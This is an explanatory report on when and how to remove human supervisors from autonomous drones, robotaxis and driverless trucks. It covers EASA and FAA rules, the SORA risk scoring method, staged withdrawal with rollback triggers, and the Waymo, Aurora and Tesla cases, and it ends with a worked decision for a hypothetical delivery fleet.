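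EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover only systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency still had to respond to comments on the rules, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A June 2026 draft of new guidance does extend to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, both of which earlier guidance left out. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would not at first accept learned components in the two most safety-critical classes of software.

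The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, is also late. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish it, as ARP6983 and ED-324, in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group's page, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

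The FAA started with individual products instead of general rules. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to airline pilots. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, and chose this function because bad advice would do little harm when a pilot could reject it. That is a sensible place to start, but experience with advice to pilots provides little evidence about what happens when there is no pilot.

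Some engineers see more agreement than this. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that guidance in aviation, nuclear power and space has converged on independent checks of learned software and a human who can override it. They are right about independent checks but overstate the agreement on human override in aviation, since EASA said in June that its new guidance opens the way to operations in which the human is "not present during the operation".

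### Part 108: a coordinator without a joystick

Ryan reported on 3 December 2026 that the FAA's proposed rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight had been under White House review since 10 July. The final version may therefore differ from the proposal.

The hypothetical fleet would only just qualify for the simpler of two kinds of approval. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), the simpler kind, a package-delivery permit, would allow up to 100 drones weighing up to 55 pounds each. An 80-pound drone like Amazon's MK30 would need an operating certificate, for which the FAA would review the operation more thoroughly and require a safety management system.

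The flight coordinator could change a drone's speed, height or heading with buttons or a touchscreen, but the FAA would not allow a joystick. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with that drone model in the previous 12 months. The proposal sets no fixed ratio of drones to coordinators, but a company could not assign anyone more drones than they can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal flight. This principle is sound if somebody measures the workload.

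The proposal is less clear about whether each flight needs a coordinator. DroneXL (2025) reads it as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do, so a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. However, the FAA's summary lists the coordinator as one of two required positions for companies with certificates. Both could be right if a company must have coordinators but does not have to assign one to every drone. The manufacturer would then largely decide whether anybody monitors the drone, though the FAA would still have to accept the drone.

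Under the proposal, drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but many aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. Drones would have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting only in the busiest airspace or above the densest population. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* objects that population density is a poor guide to the risk of midair collision, since crop-spraying aircraft, for instance, fly low over empty fields. This is a good objection, but keeping the supervisor would not solve the problem, because a person watching ten drones on a screen is unlikely to see a crop-sprayer that none of the drones' sensors has detected.

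### SORA: scoring the flight

European regulators approve many drone flights with a scoring method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The applicant first scores the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the population density below. A drone between 1 and 3 metres across, flying over a suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, scores 6. A parachute that softens the impact lowers this to 5 if there is moderately good evidence that it works.

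The company then rates the chance of meeting another aircraft and combines the two results into a level from I to VI. With a ground score of 5, the fleet would be at level IV unless its airspace was very busy. Level IV corresponds to losing control about once in 10,000 flight hours. The level also determines how much evidence the company needs on matters such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error.

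SORA's main strength is that it requires the company to provide more evidence of safety where a crash would do more harm. But the score is the same whether the controller is learned or hand-written, so someone still has to decide what counts as good evidence about a neural network.

The European drone regulation requires the company to name a remote pilot for each flight or, for autonomous operation, to allocate the pilot's duties in some other way. This resembles the argument in the fleet's safety case that something else must do every job the supervisor did.

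### Cars, robots and weapons

Rules for other machines differ a lot in what they require of a person.

| Rule | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| California permits for driverless cars | A remote operator has a communication link to the car but need not drive it |
| German law on autonomous driving (2021) | A "technical supervisor" can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres, without watching all the time |
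| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | A licensed operator is responsible for a car with nobody in charge on board |
| EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Where relevant, a supervisor can stop or restart a self-driving machine remotely, or move it to a safe position |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People can understand, override and stop the system, and know the danger of trusting it too much |
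| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |

The British act also requires the car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but regulators will struggle to apply it without a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

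The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to check machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a robot that keeps learning at work, but lawyers can dispute whether it covers a network whose weights are fixed after training, which is the usual design. The FAA distinguishes more clearly between "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Its first approvals are for learned AI.

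According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA's proposed rules are meant to put its requirements into practice.

Existing standards for industrial robots suit walking robots poorly because they rely heavily on stopping the machine, which can make a two-legged robot fall. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Until that standard is ready, a factory has to either make its own case that the robot can stop safely or keep people out of its reach.

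The American weapons directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment. It does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. A commander can exercise this judgment when deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive gives commanders flexibility, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a particular weapon complies.

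### Two complaints about the same rules

One criticism of regulators is that they require human oversight without evidence that it helps. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight most of them rely on, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable by putting a person nominally in charge. Green was writing about government decisions, but the Waymo agent who misidentified a school bus had a very similar role. EASA concedes that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong.

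The opposite complaint is that regulators are removing human pilots without evidence that the machines can fly safely without them. DLA Piper reports that companies whose skilled pilots fly by hand fear the proposed Part 108 would ground them. In a passage quoted by DroneXL, the FAA justifies dropping the pilot certificate requirement partly by saying that the industry has come to rely on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention". The industry's reliance on technology is not evidence that the practice is safe. CSIS adds that expanding drone flights without enough inspectors would risk undermining public confidence.

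Both complaints are justified, and both arise because regulators seldom have figures for how many accidents supervisors prevent and how many they cause. Part 108 would supply some of the missing data by requiring companies to report each drone's flight hours, its unplanned landings and any damage above $500. But the FAA's summary of the reporting duties does not mention interventions by flight coordinators. If the final rule also leaves them out, the agency will be able to calculate each company's accident rate but will not know whether its coordinators affect it.

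## Withdrawing the supervisor in stages

A company with legal approval to fly without supervisors can still withdraw them in stages. It can decide in advance what evidence it needs before taking each step and what event would make it reverse that step.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | What to measure | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: a pilot flies, and nothing carries out the controller's commands | Simulated flights, including known hazards | How often pilot and controller disagree, and whose choice was safer | A dangerous command that engineers cannot explain |
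| One supervisor per drone | Few dangerous commands in silent running; tests showing that the supervisor can always take over | Interventions, replayed without the supervisor | A takeover that fails |
| One supervisor for several drones | Software handles the hazards that leave only seconds to act | Share of hazards the supervisor catches; waiting time for calls | Either figure crosses a set limit |
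| Remote assistance only | Safeguards replace the useful interventions; the drone stays safe if nobody answers | Accidents, near misses, wrong answers, missing requests | An accident, or a near miss that the safety case ruled out |
| Nobody | A long record of unanswered requests that ended safely | Accidents, near misses, stranded drones | The same, or a drone that nobody can recover |

Silent running exposes no one to the controller's mistakes, but it hides the consequences of some of them. If the controller always steers slightly too far left, a drone under its control would gradually drift into a wall. In silent running the pilot keeps the drone on course, so engineers see only small disagreements between the pilot and the controller. They see where those errors lead only in the second stage, when the controller is in charge.

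In the fourth stage, staff answer questions but nobody watches the machine, so it is already operating unsupervised. It therefore has to be safe when no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes such a requirement for Aurora's driverless trucks, which make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote specialist does not respond.

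Returning to an earlier stage also requires trained supervisors. A company that dismisses its supervisors when it reaches the fourth stage will have to ground its drones after a serious fault while it hires and trains replacements. It could instead keep a few supervisors in practice by having them watch a sample of flights.

### Fewer interventions, for better or worse

Suppose the hypothetical delivery fleet's supervisors intervene 400 times in one year and 200 times in the next, over the same hours and routes. The controller may have caused half as many hazards, or the supervisors may have noticed half as many. The company can tell the difference by planting simulated faults in the supervisors' displays:

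estimated hazards = interventions / share of planted faults caught

| | Interventions | Planted faults caught | Estimated hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 90% | 444 |
| Second year, safer controller | 200 | 90% | 222 |
| Second year, less attentive supervisors | 200 | 45% | 444 |

If the planted faults are easier to notice than real ones, the company will underestimate the hazards. It also has to leave needless interventions out of the count.

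Other measurements do not depend on anyone's attention. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists hard braking and distance from other road users among the data the company can use to detect a change in risk. If interventions halve but the drones pass just as close to obstacles as before, the supervisors have probably become less attentive. Reviewers can also watch recordings of flights without interventions and count the hazards the supervisor missed. Aurora has cameras in its cabs to check whether human operators are paying attention.

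Requests for remote assistance need a different check because the machine makes them. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reports that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gives no figures. Overconfident software can also cause such a fall, though inattentive agents cannot. If a car mistakes a closed ramp for an open one, it makes no request, and the error lowers the rate.

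### Waymo takes out the driver

Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), its cars had driven more than 20 million miles since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

The paper also reports a real example of the replay calculation described for the delivery fleet. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, of which only 65,000 were driverless. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over, which would have made the total about two and a half times as high. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Publishing the estimate was useful because the 18 actual contacts alone would have made the software look much safer.

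*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether to remove the human operator. Waymo assesses whether the car avoids crashes, completes trips without a driver and follows the rules of the road. It examines these abilities most closely when it removes the operator, because the operator is a safeguard. The final decision combines test results with "safety and engineering judgment", which is harder for outsiders to check than a number.

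Waymo also tested urgent situations in which another road user does something unexpected. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company used these tests before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. Those rides did not initially use freeways. Waymo added them later, then withdrew from them in November 2026 after its cars entered roadworks. It chose to narrow the operating limits instead of putting drivers back in the cars.

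### Aurora puts an observer back

Aurora writes separate safety cases for trucks with and without a human operator. The case for trucks with an operator includes claims about the operator's training and ability to control the truck. In the driverless case, Aurora has to replace those claims with others. Aurora publicly reported that its measure of readiness for launch was 97 percent at the end of October 2024, and promised not to start driverless operations until the safety case was complete.

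As part of its evidence, Aurora recreated fatal truck crashes on the route between Dallas and Houston in its own simulator. It reported that its software would have prevented all 29 crashes in which the software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the software avoids certain human mistakes in that simulator. It does not rule out mistakes that a human driver would not make.

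Aurora (2025) announced that it had completed its safety case before beginning driverless deliveries in late April 2025. By the time of the announcement, its trucks had driven more than 1,200 driverless miles, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. Less than three weeks later, a person was back in the driver's seat.

PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, agreed to the request in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* but maintained that the observer was unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer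 would be able to intervene if necessary. If so, the trucks had returned to the second stage, even though Aurora called the person an observer.

Aurora had driven more than 6,000 driverless miles by then. Even if there were no crashes in those miles, the zero-failure rule would show only that the crash rate was below 500 per million miles, so they could not settle the disagreement. PACCAR's caution was reasonable for a truck with prototype parts, even if the software was sound.

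In July 2026, Aurora launched a new fleet without observers, using trucks from another manufacturer, International. Heavy Duty Trucking had reported that Aurora would first complete a separate safety case for these trucks. An employee sometimes rides in the back to help with roadside problems, but Heavy Duty Trucking quotes Aurora as saying that this person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". PACCAR still had no plans to take drivers out of its own autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

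Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But at the end of July, only a few of its 25 trucks were the new model, so an observer probably sat in the driver's seat for most of those miles. Separate figures for miles with and without an observer would be better evidence for removing the observer than the total.

### Tesla moves its monitors

Tesla began offering rides without an employee on board in "a few" of its Austin cars on 22 January 2026, seven months after the service started, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) reported that monitors were still following in separate cars. A monitor in a following car has a worse view of the road ahead than one in the taxi, so there was less supervision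 than before, but the taxis were still effectively supervised if the monitor could stop them.

Later in 2026, an outside project logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor on board. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* also reports that a passenger had recently filmed one of the cars driving through a line of plastic bollards. Street images show the bollards had been there since February 2024.

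On 3 September, Tesla also put its Cybercab into service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, which makes putting a supervisor back on board harder. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day to examine how Tesla certified that the car meets safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in the first two months. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The tests were much faster, so this difference does not show that test drivers made the cars more dangerous. A fair comparison would need the mileage for each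 kind of driving at similar speeds. Crash reports and ride counts by outsiders are much weaker evidence for removing a monitor than the replayed interventions Waymo published.

Aurora, Waymo and Tesla all kept remote staff. Aurora's can only give advice. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. That can clear a blocked road, but it also brings back the risk of human driving errors. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report from Tesla that classifies one incident as a remote-operator collision. None of the companies has reached the final stage, operating without remote staff, so their records cannot show how safe that would be.

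### A decision for the delivery fleet

In the replayed log, supervisors prevented 12 accidents, and the controller caused one despite them. The engineers replay the log again with a runtime filter, which stops 10 of the 12:

accidents left = 12 − 10 + 1 = 3

estimated unsupervised rate = 3 / 50,000 = 6 per 100,000 hours

This is still above the supervised fleet's rate of 4 per 100,000 hours. But one of the three accidents happened near a building site, so the company bars flights near such sites. Excluding that accident leaves two, or a rate of 4, the same as the supervised fleet's.

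The match is unreliable, partly because the company chose the restriction after looking at the accidents. It could make any log look safer by barring flights wherever an accident happened, but next year's accidents may happen elsewhere. It should test the restriction on a different year's flights, and exclude flights near building sites from the supervised rate too.

The filter may also do worse in the air than in the replay, because it misses cables or triggers needless emergency landings. Small changes in these assumptions can make the unsupervised fleet worse than the supervised one.

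| Assumption | Accidents in 50,000 hours | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2 | 4 |
| Needless landings cause one accident | 3 | 6 |
| The filter stops 8 of the 12, not 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 10 |

The company would also gain little from a general release. Removing the remaining supervisors would save 5,000 hours of work a year, or about three full-time jobs. That saving is too small to justify exposing everyone under 250,000 flights a year to a risk this uncertain.

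The estimate is good enough for a limited trial. Ten drones could fly with remote assistance only, over farmland and to gardens that staff have surveyed for cables. They would fly 5,000 hours in a year. At the estimated rate, the company should expect 0.2 accidents. Even if the filter and the restriction had no effect, it should expect only 1.3.

The other 90 drones should keep their supervisors but carry the same filter. In 45,000 hours, they would provide a much better test of whether the filter can stop 10 out of 12 accidents, and a person would still be there when it fails. The supervisors would need to let the filter act first when there is time, or the company would again have to rely on replays.

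The ten drones should return to supervision after one accident. This rule has an 18 percent chance of ending the trial within the year if the true accident rate is an acceptable 4 per 100,000 hours, and a 73 percent chance if it is an unacceptable 26. A year without an accident would justify a larger trial, but it would fall far short of the 75,000 accident-free hours needed to show that the fleet meets its target.

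### After each retraining

The ten drones' record comes from one version of the controller. When engineers retrain the controller, only some of that evidence remains valid.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Garden surveys | Valid until something in the garden changes |
| Test images | Reusable if engineers did not train on them, but the new network has to take the test again |
| Tests of the filter and fallback | Valid if their code, their sensors and the drone are the same, and they do not use the retrained network |
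| Replayed interventions and simulated hazards | Run them all again |
| Proofs about the network, and alarm thresholds | Start again, because the network's outputs have changed |
| Accident-free flight hours | Useful background, but not hours flown by the new version |

Engineers will probably use the 400 interventions to train the next controller, which may then pass all 400 replays without being any better at handling new hazards. They should keep some interventions out of the training data to test it with.

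Aurora's policy is to keep a complete safety case for every release. Waymo tests every release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths suggested by remote staff. That check is sensible, but the tests for each release should also include wrong answers from remote staff, because the agent who misidentified a school bus in Austin was answering a question, not suggesting a path.

A new version should then repeat the early stages, first silent running and then a few supervised drones. Ten drones make about 480 flights in a week, which gives a 99 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 flights but only a 5 percent chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. A small first release can therefore reveal common faults before they reach the whole fleet, but the company still has to search for rare ones in simulation.

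### Who may ground the fleet

Aurora's grounding policy for its test vehicles encourages any employee to report what they believe is an unreasonable safety risk, and a report can lead to grounding. The delivery company could go further and let any supervisor, technician or remote assistant stop take-offs without asking a manager. Software should also stop take-offs when a drone disappears without explanation, as it could have done before the second crane collision at Tolleson. A false alarm would usually only delay some parcels.

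Restarting should be harder than stopping. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders approves each release, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. They can order expensive repairs, but they also have a commercial reason to keep the trucks moving. The delivery company should therefore give a veto to a safety officer whose pay does not depend on the number of deliveries. Outsiders may also have the power to stop the company, as PACCAR and California's Department of Motor Vehicles showed.

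The order also has to cover drones already in the air. Most can fly home, but if the fault is in the landing software, as it was in Amazon's Oregon crashes, they could still crash when they get there. The company needs a way to land them that does not depend on the newly updated software, and it should test that method before each release.
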